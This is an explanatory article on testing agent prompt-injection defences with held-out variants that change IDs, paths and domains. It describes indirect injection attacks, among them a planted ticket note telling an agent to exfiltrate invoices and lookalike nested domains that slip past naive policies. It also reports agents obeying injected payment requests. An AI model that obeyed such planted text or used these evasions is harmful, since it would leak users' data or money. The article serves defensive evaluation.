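# Held-out variants for agent security benchmarks: changing identifiers, paths and domains to test whether defences overfit

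## Agent security benchmarks, and what a defence can memorise

An agent security benchmark is a set of simulated tasks that measures whether an AI agent still does its work, and only its work, when someone has planted hostile instructions in the data it reads. An agent here is a language model that acts by calling tools such as email, file access or payments. Developers use the benchmarks to compare defences, which are anything they add to make the agent resist attack, such as a prompt, a classifier, extra training or a policy that checks tool calls. Every test contains specific values (a customer ID, a file path, a domain, a recipient), and in a fixed test set these stay the same from run to run. A defence can therefore score well by fitting those values, then fail against an attack that differs only in the address the data would be sent to. Held-out variants are copies of the tests with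 new values, which the benchmark's designer withholds from the defence's developers until the defence is final. They measure how much of a good score depends on the old values.

### How an agent calls tools, and how an attacker reaches it

A language model only produces text, so to turn it into an agent, a developer gives it descriptions of tools it can call. OpenAI's *function calling* guide, for instance, has developers define each function with a JSON schema, a machine-readable description of the fields a call should contain. When the model needs a tool, it outputs a structured request, such as the name of a send-email function with a recipient and a body. The application's code runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes. The model reads the result, then calls another tool or answers the user. For example, an agent that has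 to pay a bill in a text file first calls a tool that reads the file and then one that sends the money.

The contents of the file thus reach the model in the same stream of text as the user's request. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, trace the security problem to this point: language models operate directly on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker writes an instruction into an email, file or web page and waits for the agent to read it. If the model follows the instruction, it acts with whatever access the user has given it. The attacker needs no access to the model or to the user's account, only to some place from which the agent reads. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described such attacks on real applications. (In a direct injection, the hostile text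 is part of the user's own input.)

### The parts of a test case

Debenedetti and colleagues at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs built AgentDojo, which *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes as the most prevalent benchmark for this problem. It is still in use, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports runs of 13 models on it. Each AgentDojo test case has five parts.

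The *environment data* is the content that the agent's tools read and change in a simulated application, such as an inbox, a calendar or a cloud drive. AgentDojo has four environments (office work, Slack, travel booking and banking), and all their data is invented.

The *user task* is a request in ordinary language, for example to pay a bill or summarise a day's appointments. The benchmark stores each task with a reference sequence of tool calls that solves it.

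The *attacker task*, which AgentDojo calls an injection task, has the same format. It describes what the attacker wants the agent to do, such as sending private data to an outside address.

The *injection point* is a placeholder in the environment data where the hostile text goes. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that these placeholders sit where untrusted content would naturally appear, in email bodies or file contents, with realistic text around them. An attack function takes the attacker task and returns a text for each placeholder. AgentDojo uses the reference sequence to find placeholders that the agent will come across while doing the user's task, because hostile text in an email that the agent never opens would test nothing.

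The *checker* is the code that decides whether the agent completed the user task and whether the attacker achieved their goal, with a separate function for each. Both functions inspect the state of the environment after the run, so an email sent for the attacker counts whatever the agent claims in its answer. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against having a language model judge the runs because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

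AgentDojo combines every user task with every attacker task in the same environment. The first version had 629 cases, built from 97 user tasks and 27 attacker tasks, and Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, count 949 in a later one. Combining tasks this way adds cases but no new values. One bank account number, US133000000121212121212, is the attacker's account in at least four different attacker tasks, as shown by the examples in Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a UK government port of the benchmark, and the item-level results in Stanford AIMS Lab's *AgentDojo* dataset. The banking suite has nine attacker tasks and 16 user tasks, which makes 144 cases. A defence that had memorised that account number could recognise the payment in 64 of them.

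The legitimate values are just as fixed. One user task has the agent share a document with a particular Gmail address, which is the same in every run. The AgentDojo paper calls the benchmark a dynamic framework, and researchers can add tasks, defences and attacks to it. But its placeholders vary the wording around the attacker's goal, while the account number or address is written into the goal itself.

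### Attack success and utility

Researchers summarise the checker's verdicts in three rates:

- Attack success rate (ASR) = attacked runs that reach the attacker's goal ÷ all attacked runs.
- Utility without attack = attack-free runs that complete the user's task ÷ all attack-free runs.
- Utility under attack = attacked runs that complete the user's task ÷ all attacked runs.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues use the definition of utility under attack given above, but Debenedetti and colleagues also require that the run have no adversarial side effects. An agent that does its job but also leaks a file therefore counts as a success under the first definition and a failure under the second. The looser definition is more convenient for comparing variants because the ASR already includes the leak.

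ASR means little by itself, because an agent that refuses every request has an ASR of zero. In results listed by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, a classifier that looks for injections lowered the ASR of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, from 57.69% to 7.95%, but it also lowered utility under attack from 50.01% to 21.14%. A model can also have a low ASR because it is not very capable. In the original AgentDojo experiments, Command R+ had an ASR of 0.95% but completed only about a quarter of the user tasks even when there was no attack. Debenedetti and colleagues observe that weak models often fail at the attacker's task even when the injection has worked.

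The rates also depend on the test code. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found AgentDojo cases in which the hostile text overwrote the bill the agent had to pay, and a checker that failed the agent for sending one extra message. After they corrected such faults, utility under attack for GPT-4o with no defence rose from 60.87% to 72.19%. Published ASRs for the same undefended model under the benchmark's standard attack range from 31.4% in Inspect Evals' port to the 57.69% above, with 47.69% on AgentDojo's leaderboard. Differences in task versions and agent code may explain much of that spread. Comparing old and new values is only worthwhile within one version of the code.

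### Where a defence could keep a value

Li and colleagues sort defences into four kinds, which correspond roughly to a prompt, a classifier, a trained model and a tool-call policy. Each can store a domain or a file path.

A *prompt* defence adds guidance to the text that the agent receives. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after every tool call, and Spotlighting marks tool outputs so that the model treats them as untrusted. Neither technique uses values from a test, but a developer who tunes the prompt by pasting in failed cases as examples also includes the addresses and paths from those cases, and the model can then match on them.

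*Classifiers* read the tool output before the agent does. ProtectAI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small models, while PromptArmor uses a large language model to find and remove hostile instructions. If the same domain appears repeatedly in the hostile training examples, the classifier may learn to treat that domain as a sign of attack. A detector can also be paired with a hand-written list of suspicious strings, where such a domain would at least be visible.

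With a *trained model*, the developer changes the agent itself. StruQ separates the user's query from outside data and fine-tunes the model to respond only to the query. SecAlign trains the model on preferences between responses, so that it favours the user's instruction over instructions in the data. Anything such a model has memorised is in its weights and can't be found by reading the code, so the practical way to look for it is to run the model on other values.

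A *tool-call policy* checks or restricts what the agent may do, even if the model has been misled. Such policies are one kind of what Li and colleagues call system-level defences. Among these, Tool Filter limits the agent to the tools that the user's task needs, and CaMeL translates the request into code and controls where data may flow. Progent updates its rules on tool access as the agent works. A policy can store specific values explicitly, in a blocklist of forbidden destinations or an allowlist of permitted ones. An attacker with a new address gets past a memorised blocklist, whereas a memorised allowlist stops the agent from writing to a new but legitimate recipient.

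The boundaries are not sharp. *StepGuard* (2026), for example, describes a trained guard model that sits where a policy would, just before the tool runs. A defence that can store a value also may not contain one, so whether real defences depend on such values has to be tested by experiment.

### One test, two defences

For example, a support agent might work for a company that bills business customers. A staff member asks it to export customer C-1042's invoices to a folder named in the request and email a summary to the account manager, whose address is in the customer's record. Only authorised staff can edit that record. The agent also reads the customer's support ticket, where outsiders can add notes. One note contains an instruction to send the exported file to an address at billing-archive.example, a domain unrelated to the request.

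In the terms above, the staff member's request is the user task and the ticket note is the injection point. The attacker task is to get the file to the outside domain. The checker looks for the invoices in the right folder, the summary in the account manager's inbox, and any message that carries the file to the attacker's address.

Two teams each build a tool-call policy. Defence A blocks every destination whose domain is on a list its builders compiled from the attacks they saw during development. Defence B allows a destination only if the user named it or the trusted customer record contains it.

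Suppose the model follows the note's instructions and requests the transfer. Defence A refuses because billing-archive.example is on its list, while Defence B refuses because the domain appears in neither the request nor the record. Both allow the export and the summary. Each therefore has an ASR of zero and full utility on this test, so the benchmark gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

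Now change the attacker's domain to ledger-copy.example and leave everything else alone. Defence A has no entry for it, so the file goes out. Defence B refuses exactly as before. (This does depend on the model's attempting the transfer. If it ignores the note, neither policy has anything to block and the two look equal again.)

A *template* is a test with slots in place of its concrete values, here the customer ID, the folder, the account manager and the attacker's domain. The values that fill the slots are its *parameters*. A *variant* is the template with one set of values filled in, so the tests with billing-archive.example and ledger-copy.example are two variants of one template. The billing-archive.example test is a *development variant* because defence A's builders could inspect it and tune on it. The ledger-copy.example test is a *held-out variant* if they could not see it until they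 had frozen their defence. Defence A shows *parameter overfitting*, which means that it works on the values its builders used to develop it but fails on others that play the same role, here that of a destination nobody authorised.

Parameter overfitting can reduce utility without letting any attack succeed. If the builders of defence B had copied the account manager's address into the policy instead of looking it up in the record on each run, every attack in the example would still fail. But in a variant with a different account manager, the summary email would not get through, so utility would drop while the ASR stayed at zero.

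Changing a value can also change the score for reasons unrelated to the defence. In one experiment on GPT-4o, Debenedetti and colleagues compared hostile text that didn't name the user with hostile text that used the wrong name. The attack success rate was 45.8% with no name and 23.2% with the wrong one. A designer who renames the user in the environment but not in the attack text would therefore weaken the attack, and might credit the defence with the difference.

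Parameter overfitting is one way to score well on a benchmark without being secure, but there are others. It is narrower than "bench-maxxing", the term Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) use in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* for fine-tuning models on a benchmark's formats and environments. Li and colleagues describe a shortcut that involves no stored values. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks need a plan that changes as the agent learns more, so a defence can look secure simply by holding the agent to its initial plan. New domains and customer IDs would not change that defence's score. Exposing the shortcut requires different tasks, and Li and colleagues wrote 60 for AgentDyn.

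## Evidence that defences depend on the values they were built on

A direct test of parameter overfitting would involve running several finished defences on a benchmark, then rerunning them with only the customer IDs, paths, domains and recipients replaced. None of the studies in this section reports that comparison. The closest one keeps the tests fixed and removes stored domains from a single policy. In the others, the wording, the task or the whole dataset also changes, so a lower score could have several causes.

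### A policy with and without the benchmark's domains

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a tool-call policy of the same name. The policy checks each action an agent proposes, then allows it, allows it with a warning, blocks it or sends it for review. It relies mostly on 170 rules, each of which pairs a text pattern with a verdict. Yang tested the policy on 300 scenarios, each consisting of a single action, such as deleting a system file, and the verdict Yang considers correct.

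Four further rules match placeholder domains that appear in some scenarios, such as evil.com, attacker.com and exfil.example. Yang keeps these rules in a separate file, which the benchmark software loads by default but an ordinary installation does not. The policy gives the right verdict in 97.0% of scenarios with the four rules and 95.0% without them, so they correct six of the 15 errors it otherwise makes. Yang attributes the whole difference to these rules and reports the lower figure as the main result, because a real deployment would get its list of hostile domains from threat-intelligence feeds.

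Yang didn't change the domains in the tests, but new names would match none of the four rules, so accuracy would fall from 97.0% to 95.0%, or further if any of the other 170 rules also depends on the old names. The drop would be only two points partly because the average covers all 300 scenarios, including 133 harmless actions that the policy should allow. A stored domain also raises the score only where nothing else about the action shows that it is harmful. For example, if a command downloads a script from evil.com and runs it at once, a general rule against running downloaded scripts blocks it whatever the domain.

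The 95.0% score without the four rules is still not a held-out result, because Yang developed the rest of the policy on the same 300 scenarios. The score rose from 44.3% with 22 rules (version 0.2.0) to 94.0% with 68 (version 0.3.0) and 97.7% with 86 (version 0.3.1). Much of that rise may be real progress, since 22 rules leave a lot uncovered. But new rules that fitted only these scenarios would produce the same rise, and a score on the development set can't be used to tell which happened. Yang also publishes a split of 204 development and 96 test scenarios for other researchers, but the headline figure covers all 300.

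### New cases for the same policy

To check for overfitting, Yang wrote a second corpus of 630 scenarios after freezing the rules of version 0.4.0. This corpus differs from the first in far more than its values. It covers tools and programming languages that the first leaves out, and about 95 scenarios disguise a command, for example by encoding its characters.

Yang did not keep the rules frozen. When a scenario exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the scenario in the test. The reported accuracy of 96.7% therefore describes a policy that Yang had already corrected on these cases, and Yang says it is not a zero-shot result (one on cases that played no part in development). Two other tables in the paper give 95.4% for the same corpus. The results tables don't show how the frozen rules scored before the first patch, which is what a benchmark designer would most like to know.

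The second corpus did expose a gap in the first, which barely tests how AgentTrust handles disguised commands. AgentTrust has a component that decodes these commands before applying its rules. Switching it off made no difference on the original 300 scenarios, where accuracy stayed at 95.0%. On the 630 scenarios in the second corpus, it lowered accuracy from 95.4% to 90.3% and raised the share of dangerous actions the policy let through from 6.4% to 15.7%. Putting new domains into the original scenarios would not have revealed this, because few of them contain a disguised command.

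A lower score on a second test set is also weak evidence of overfitting if the mix of cases differs. For comparison, Yang ran a simple blocklist of 50 patterns on both sets. It missed about the same share of dangerous actions on each, 88.4% on the first and 85.2% on the second. Its accuracy still fell from 49.3% to 37.9%, because the second set has proportionally fewer harmless actions (30% against 44%), which a blocklist that rarely blocks anything gets right by default.

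### A suite with randomised cases

An experiment in *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looks at first like a test of new values. OpenAgentFlow is a policy for systems in which several agents share the same apps and data. It records sensitive values as agents read them, such as a phone number from a contacts app, and checks whether a later action would write the same value somewhere it shouldn't go. It made the right decision in 96 of 100 targeted threat cases and 95 of 100 randomised ones.

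The policy's scores of 96 on the targeted suite and 95 on the randomised suite don't compare the same tests with old and new values, because the suites contain different kinds of case. If the tests were the same, the one-point difference would be good news for the policy. The targeted suite has ten high-risk actions within a single app and eight payment or purchase cases, and these account for three of the policy's four errors there. The randomised suite has neither category. On that suite, the policy missed three disguised leaks and blocked two harmless contact details. These may well be the five cases that Chen and colleagues made hard on purpose. If so, the policy passed every ordinary randomised case. Chen and colleagues also don't say which fields they randomised, or whether they had finished the policy before they generated the cases.

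A better reason to expect this policy to cope with a new phone number is that it looks the number up during the session. Defence B in the earlier example does the same with the account manager's address. Such a policy can still fail because of the form a value takes. A separate suite of 300 cases included ten leaks of disguised sensitive values and ten harmless values, such as order IDs and room codes, that resembled sensitive ones. The policy's rule-based stages missed all ten leaks and blocked all ten harmless values.

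Chen and colleagues found similar faults when they installed new policy rules in a running system, which got 27 of 30 test cases right. The policy mistook short strings of digits, and the last few digits of a phone number, for a stored number. It also treated email addresses that differed only in capital letters as different addresses. Swapping one ordinary phone number for another of the same length would not reveal any of these failures.

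Defences can also perform very differently on two suites when nobody fitted them to either. Chen and colleagues ran Llama Guard, a general safety classifier from Meta, as a baseline. It made the right decision in 87.33% of the 300 cases but in only 51.00% of the 200 threat cases. It stopped 77.91% of the attacks in the first suite and 40.52% in the second. Chen and colleagues did not train the classifier further, so the gap probably arises because the second suite contains attacks that are harder to recognise from text alone.

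### Classifiers that react to single words

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most tightly controlled evidence on classifiers and trained models. All its test inputs are harmless, so its results concern false refusals, not missed attacks.

One of their experiments uses 113 harmless prompts, each containing three words that are common in attacks, like "sudo" or "override". They ran five classifiers on these prompts with and without those words, and on about 4,000 ordinary harmless prompts from other collections. The table gives the percentage of prompts each classifier rejected.

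| Classifier | Ordinary harmless prompts | Harmless prompts with trigger words | The same prompts without the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1 | 58.5 | 47.7 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| FMOPS | 65.3 | 86.7 | 78.7 |
| Deepset | 65.9 | 87.6 | 86.7 |

Li and colleagues say that a single trigger word raises false refusals by up to 50%. That figure seems to come from the first two columns, where Lakera Guard's rate rises by 49.4 points. But those columns contain different prompts, so the rise combines the effect of the trigger words with that of every other difference between the prompts. The last two columns hold the prompts constant, and the effect there is about 11 points for Lakera Guard, 30 for ProtectAI, and less than one for Deepset, which rejects most of these prompts anyway.

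Some classifiers respond strongly to particular strings, while others hardly respond at all. It is less clear whether the same is true for domains and customer IDs. A classifier might give a word like "override" heavy weight without having memorised anything specific to one benchmark, because the word's meaning makes it suspicious in many contexts. An arbitrary account number has no such meaning, so if removing one changed a classifier's verdict, memorisation would be a much more plausible explanation.

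Models trained to resist injection gave mixed results on the same prompts. Llama 3 refused 7.08% of them without a defence, 12.39% after StruQ training and 15.93% after SecAlign training. Mistral refused 2.65% without a defence and 15.04% after StruQ, but none after SecAlign.

### Position and topic

Li and colleagues also tested whether trained models treat the later part of a prompt as suspicious, since attack text often comes late in the training examples. They put two harmless exam questions into one prompt and counted refusals for each. On questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, Llama 3 with StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. Without the defence it refused 0.5% and 4%. Mistral with SecAlign refused 1.1% and 89.6%.

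A model that distrusts whatever text comes second will do so regardless of the identifiers or domains in it, so held-out variants that kept the original layout would give it the same score as before. In an agent benchmark, this bias could look like security, because tool outputs come after the user's request. The bias would show up, if at all, as lower utility when the agent needed something from the later text.

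Li and colleagues also argue, on weaker evidence, that trained models do badly on subjects missing from their defence training. Llama 3's average accuracy on three exams in science, general knowledge and mathematics fell from 31.6% without a defence to 12.8% with StruQ and 22.4% with SecAlign. But they didn't run a matching set of familiar topics, so the fall could reflect general damage to the model. For three of the four defended models, the exam average also equals, to within rounding, the mean accuracy in the two-question experiment. If these are the same runs, part of the fall is due to the position of the second question, and the topic result isn't independent evidence.

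### Probes and AgentDojo's reused accounts

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a language model's hidden states, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. Developers like probes because they take little computation to run alongside the model. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) trained probes on AgentDojo runs from six open models to detect when the agent has just read an injection.

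AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Under the usual evaluation method, the probes scored 0.97 to 1.00. But that method takes its harmless cases from other moments in the same attacked runs, before or after the injection arrives, so the attacks also differ from the harmless cases in when they occur and how much text the agent has just read.

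To test how much those differences reveal, Kale and Vishwanath built a baseline that uses only seven numbers. Four measure how far the conversation has progressed, and three measure the lengths of the prompt and tool outputs. Without access to the text or the model, the baseline scored 0.96 to 0.98 in applications included in its training data and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones.

They then wrote harmless cases that match each attack more closely. A *clean twin* is the same point in the same task, without the injection. A *look-alike* puts a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. They trained a second set of probes with twins and look-alikes among the harmless examples, and tested both sets of probes in familiar and new applications. The table shows the percentage of cases the probes flagged at the default threshold, as a median over the six models.

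| Test case | Usual training, familiar applications | Matched training, familiar applications | Usual training, new applications | Matched training, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80 | 17 | 70 | 6 |
| Harmless look-alike | 98 | 11 | 94 | 10 |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90 | 33 | 82 | 15 |
| Attack in plain text | 98 | 96 | 95 | 58 |

Part of the improvement on twins comes from fitting the classifier differently, since the new classifier with the old data flagged 59% of them. Nearly all of the improvement on look-alikes comes from the new examples. In a separate comparison, each kind of example mostly reduced false alarms on its own kind. Adding only twins to the training data cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22% but left those on look-alikes at 89%. Adding only look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12%, but those on twins only to 37%.

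Kale and Vishwanath also acknowledge that part of their probes' success in familiar applications may come from memorised values. AgentDojo reuses one attacker account per application, identified by the bank account number in the earlier example and by an email address in the office and travel applications.

A defence can still overfit to fixed values when some attacks are held out. Kale and Vishwanath trained on half of the attacker tasks and found that the results held on the other half. But the unseen attacker tasks in the banking application include one that sends money to the same account as the training tasks, so the account identifier appears on both sides of the split. Dividing AgentDojo by task is a natural choice, but any such split has the same leak.

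Testing on new applications removes the repeated account numbers. Kale and Vishwanath trained probes on two of the four applications and tested them on the other two. The AUROC for telling an attack from its clean twin was 0.92, compared with 0.98 in familiar applications, so most of the probes' ability to rank attacks above twins doesn't depend on the repeated strings. The fall of 0.06 could mean that the probes relied partly on the account numbers, but the tools, data and tasks were also new, and the probes had learned from only two applications. Changing only the account numbers within the familiar applications would separate these explanations.

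The probes with matched training flagged 96% of plain-text attacks in familiar applications and 58% in new ones, a much steeper drop than in AUROC. Their scores were lower overall in new applications, so many attacks that still scored above their twins no longer reached the fixed threshold. A team that measured only detection at that threshold might attribute the whole drop to memorisation.

### Leaving out whole datasets

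*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) changes the most between training and test. It combines 18 public datasets totalling about 105,000 prompts. Some datasets contain attacks, including jailbreaks and indirect injections, and others contain harmless text such as Enron emails. Fomin trained probes on the hidden states of four language models to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones.

Cross-validation, the usual test for such a classifier, splits the pooled prompts into parts and tests on each part after training on the rest. Every dataset therefore contributes to both training and testing. Fomin compared this with leaving out one complete dataset at a time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 with cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets left out. Across the four models, the difference ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

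An ordinary held-out test set gave no warning of this. Six of the datasets come with official test splits, and on those unseen prompts the same probe scored 0.997. The fall appeared only once the probe had seen nothing from the same source. It also varied a good deal from one dataset to another, as these accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B show:

| Dataset | Official test split | Whole dataset left out |
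|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

(The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences mean little.)

Fomin suggests that the probes partly learned to recognise where a prompt came from. Six datasets contain only attacks and five only harmless prompts, so recognising one of these datasets is enough to classify the prompt. The sources were easy to recognise, as a classifier trained to name them was right 96.6% of the time. But the one-sided datasets don't explain all of the difference between the two methods, which was still 12.5 points among five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt in reasonable numbers.

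Attempts to confirm the explanation were less successful. Fomin broke the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B into features that can be inspected individually, and looked at the 50 that mattered most to the classifier. Fourteen depended heavily on particular datasets. Removing them changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information, and Fomin does not claim that the fourteen cause the gap. Seven standard techniques for making classifiers generalise did not help much either. The best improved accuracy on left-out datasets by 0.7 points, and the worst reduced it by 1.75.

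These results can't show how much of the gap comes from names, domains and addresses, because the datasets also differ in format, topics and types of attack. InjecAgent is the dataset closest to an agent benchmark. It contains tool calls and their results, with concrete details such as product IDs and email addresses. When InjecAgent was left out of training, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B still detected 98.9% of its attacks, while the probe on Qwen 3.5 2B, a smaller model, detected none.

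## Choosing which values to change

To measure parameter overfitting, a benchmark designer has to change the values and keep the rest of the test the same, whereas Fomin left out whole datasets. The designer therefore needs a list of the values and what each one does in the test.

### Sorting the values by role

To make the list, the designer goes through the environment data, user task, attacker task, injection point and checker, and records each concrete value, where it occurs, and who can write to each of those places. Write access matters most because it determines whether the agent may act on the value. In the billing example, an address in the customer record comes from authorised staff, while an address in the support ticket could come from anyone.

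| Value | Where it occurs | Role | Correct behaviour after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer ID C-1042 | Request, customer record, invoice files, checker | User's task | Export the new customer's invoices |
| Export folder | Request, checker | User's task | Write to the new folder |
| Account manager's address | Customer record, checker | User's task | Email the new manager |
| billing-archive.example | Ticket note, checker | Attacker's | Refuse to send the file to the new domain |
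| Ticket number, dates, other customers' records | Environment data | Incidental | The same as before |

Changing the values in the user's task, the attacker's values and incidental values can expose different faults. A defence should let the agent use whatever customer or folder the task requires, so changing these exposes a memorised allowlist. It should also stop a transfer to any address the attacker picks, so changing that address exposes a memorised blocklist. Incidental values, such as dates and ticket numbers, shouldn't affect the result. If changing them alters it, the defence may have learned to recognise the test itself.

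Some values have more than one role. C-1042 determines both which invoices the agent should export and which file the attacker wants. If the designer changes it in the request but not in the attacker's note, the note refers to a file that may not exist, so the attack can fail even if the defence does nothing. AgentDojo's attack text may include the user's name, so the name isn't always incidental either. A value is incidental only if the user task, the attacker task and the attack text don't depend on it.

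### Earlier tests built from templates

This way of testing comes from research on language models. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool that fills the slots in a template from lists of words. It separates changes that shouldn't affect a model's answer from changes that should alter it in a known way. The sentiment of a tweet about an airline, for example, shouldn't depend on which city it mentions, but Google's commercial sentiment classifier failed 20.8% of the tests that swapped place names.

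CheckList also shows that the same kind of edit can require different answers. In one task, a model decides whether two questions are duplicates. Replacing a person's name in both questions should not change the answer, but replacing it in only one should mean they are no longer duplicates. BERT and RoBERTa, two language models of the time, failed 11.8% and 9.4% of the tests that changed both names, but 35.1% and 30.1% of those that changed one.

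In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from a popular school mathematics benchmark into templates, checked that no original values remained, and generated 50 variants of each. Most of the 25 models they tested did better on the original problems than they typically did on the variants. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. One explanation the paper offers is that some of the original problems had ended up in the models' training data.

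*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) later weakened that result by repeating the experiment on 20 of the models, with statistics that allow for some problems being harder than others. Only eight models' scores changed significantly. The new numbers in the problems also tended to be larger than the old ones, and after adjusting for this, four of the eight changes were no longer significant. New values in a security benchmark can also make its tasks harder by accident. For instance, a longer account number is harder to copy, and an agent that copies it wrongly will fail the attacker's task even without a defence. *LPDS* (2026) reuses the GSM-Symbolic templates more cautiously, with longer lists of names and objects but the original number ranges.

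### Customer IDs

The smallest change to a customer ID keeps the format and replaces the number, such as changing C-1042 to C-7318. This exposes a defence that has stored the original ID. Changing the format, to CUST/0007318 or a random string of letters and digits, exposes a rule that recognises customer IDs by their format. OpenAgentFlow has this kind of fault because it misidentifies short digit strings as phone numbers.

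The designer can also keep the ID and change whom it belongs to. Business software often serves several organisations, called *tenants*, and keeps their data apart. Each tenant may number its own customers, so two tenants may both have a C-1042. Suppose a staff member at one company asks for C-1042's invoices, and the ticket note contains an instruction to export the invoices of the other company's C-1042. A policy that compares only the customer ID with the request will allow the export.

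*Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (Lin, Cheng and Mao, 2026) builds this ambiguity into a synthetic benchmark. The benchmark involves no AI agent. It tests a monitor that watches a web application's traffic for requests the user has no right to make. The simulation has three tenants, each with 100 users who own five documents each, and it reuses document IDs across tenants. A permission therefore has to specify the tenant as well as the user, the document and the action. In each run, 240 of the 12,880 requests use a repeated ID under the wrong tenant.

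The monitor flagged every unauthorised request, including all of these, but it also flagged 33.65% of the legitimate ones. It sends a request for review whenever there is too little evidence that the user has permission, and Lin and colleagues count a review as a detection. Its perfect detection rate therefore depends a good deal on flagging anything unfamiliar, and a test containing only attacks would not show the resulting false alarms.

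An agent benchmark needs user and request IDs that don't indicate which requests are attacks. If every customer record under the attacker's control had a number above 9000, a defence could learn to recognise attacks by that range.

### File paths

A variant can change a path's folders, depth or file name. Moving the export to another folder exposes a policy that has stored the old path. Changing the depth tests how much of the path a rule compares. Suppose the user names the folder /exports/C-1042 and the policy allows the agent to write anywhere under /exports. The policy looks correct as long as the attacker's target is outside /exports. If a variant has the attacker ask for a copy in /exports/public, which outsiders can read, the policy will allow that too.

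File names often reveal what a defence should protect. *CoSec* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents keep private information within the right group when they work for one person in several online communities. In one scenario, the agent must keep a user's financial details, stored in maya_private_finance.txt, out of a shared file. A defence could guard that file because its name contains the word "private". Renaming it notes-3.txt would remove the hint. A designer can also give the revealing name to a harmless file that the user wants to share, to test for false refusals.

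### Untrusted domains

A model or classifier can reject a domain like AgentTrust's evil.com because the name sounds malicious, without checking whether anyone authorised the transfer. Real attackers can choose names that sound harmless, so variants should use domains that a supplier or accountant might own, like ledger-copy.example.

It is also useful to make the reverse change and give a legitimate contact a suspicious-looking domain. If the user's customer runs security courses at exploit-training.example, a defence that blocks email to them is probably triggered by the name. Another variant can put the trusted domain inside the hostile one. If the account manager's address is at harbor-accounts.example, the attacker might use harbor-accounts.example.ledger-copy.example, which belongs to whoever owns ledger-copy.example. A policy that only searches the address for the trusted text will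 accept it.

Harmless controls must closely resemble the attack to be informative. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) includes a task that pressures a marketing agent to send a campaign that directs people to an unapproved outside domain and asks for their credentials. The control is an internal announcement without external links or requests for credentials. An agent that refused every external link would pass both tests, but it would fail a control in which the campaign links to an approved outside domain.

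### Destinations

Most tests send the stolen data or money to a recipient the agent has never dealt with. A policy can block these transfers by checking only whether the recipient is known, not whether the user wants the transfer. To detect this, a designer needs tests that include unwanted transfers to known recipients and transfers the user requested to new ones.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) turns a written policy into rules that check each tool call. One of its rules for AgentDojo's banking tasks allows transfers only to recipients whom the user named or who appear in the account's transaction history. Under the standard attack, the attack success rate was 46.5% without a defence and zero with NOMOS, over 288 runs each. The agent tried to use the attacker's account or password in 122 of the defended runs, and NOMOS blocked every attempt.

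In eight other runs, the agent made a payment that the injection had asked for, but sent it to someone already in the history. The injection asked for a transaction that included the bank account number of the user's recent dinner companion, and in nearly all of these runs the agent paid the companion. NOMOS allowed the payments because the recipients were in the history, and the ASR doesn't count them because the attacker's goal was not met. With another model, Llama 3.3 70B, this happened in 11 of 140 runs. Those payments came to $41,250, most of it in a task where the user had only asked a question. Yu and colleagues say the remedy is to tie each payment to a request for that payment, but they have not tested this.

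NOMOS also rejected a legitimate bill because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. This case is hard for any defence, since the attacker in AgentDojo can also write in such files.

According to Yu and colleagues, seven of the nine attacker tasks in the banking suite depend on whether the user named the recipient. Replacing the attacker's account number in those tasks with another unknown one would not change the rule's verdict, but moving the attacker's account into the transaction history would. Where the correct recipient appears also matters. When Yu and colleagues ran Progent on the same suite, all 16 successful attacks occurred in tasks where the user hadn't stated the account number, such as a request to pay a bill "like last month". Variants should therefore include correct recipients named in the request, in a trusted record and in a document the user points to.

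### Role-reversed pairs

A *role-reversed pair* is two variants in which the same value is trusted in one and untrusted in the other. The easiest way to make one is to swap two values. In the billing test, for example, the customer record in the first variant could give the account manager's address at harbor-accounts.example, while an instruction in the ticket note is to send the file to ledger-copy.example. The second variant swaps the two domains and changes nothing else, so ledger-copy.example is in the customer record and harbor-accounts.example is in the note.

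| Defence | ledger-copy.example in the ticket note | ledger-copy.example in the customer record |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist that contains the domain | Refuses (correct) | Refuses (wrong) |
| Blocklist that lacks the domain | Allows (wrong) | Allows (correct) |
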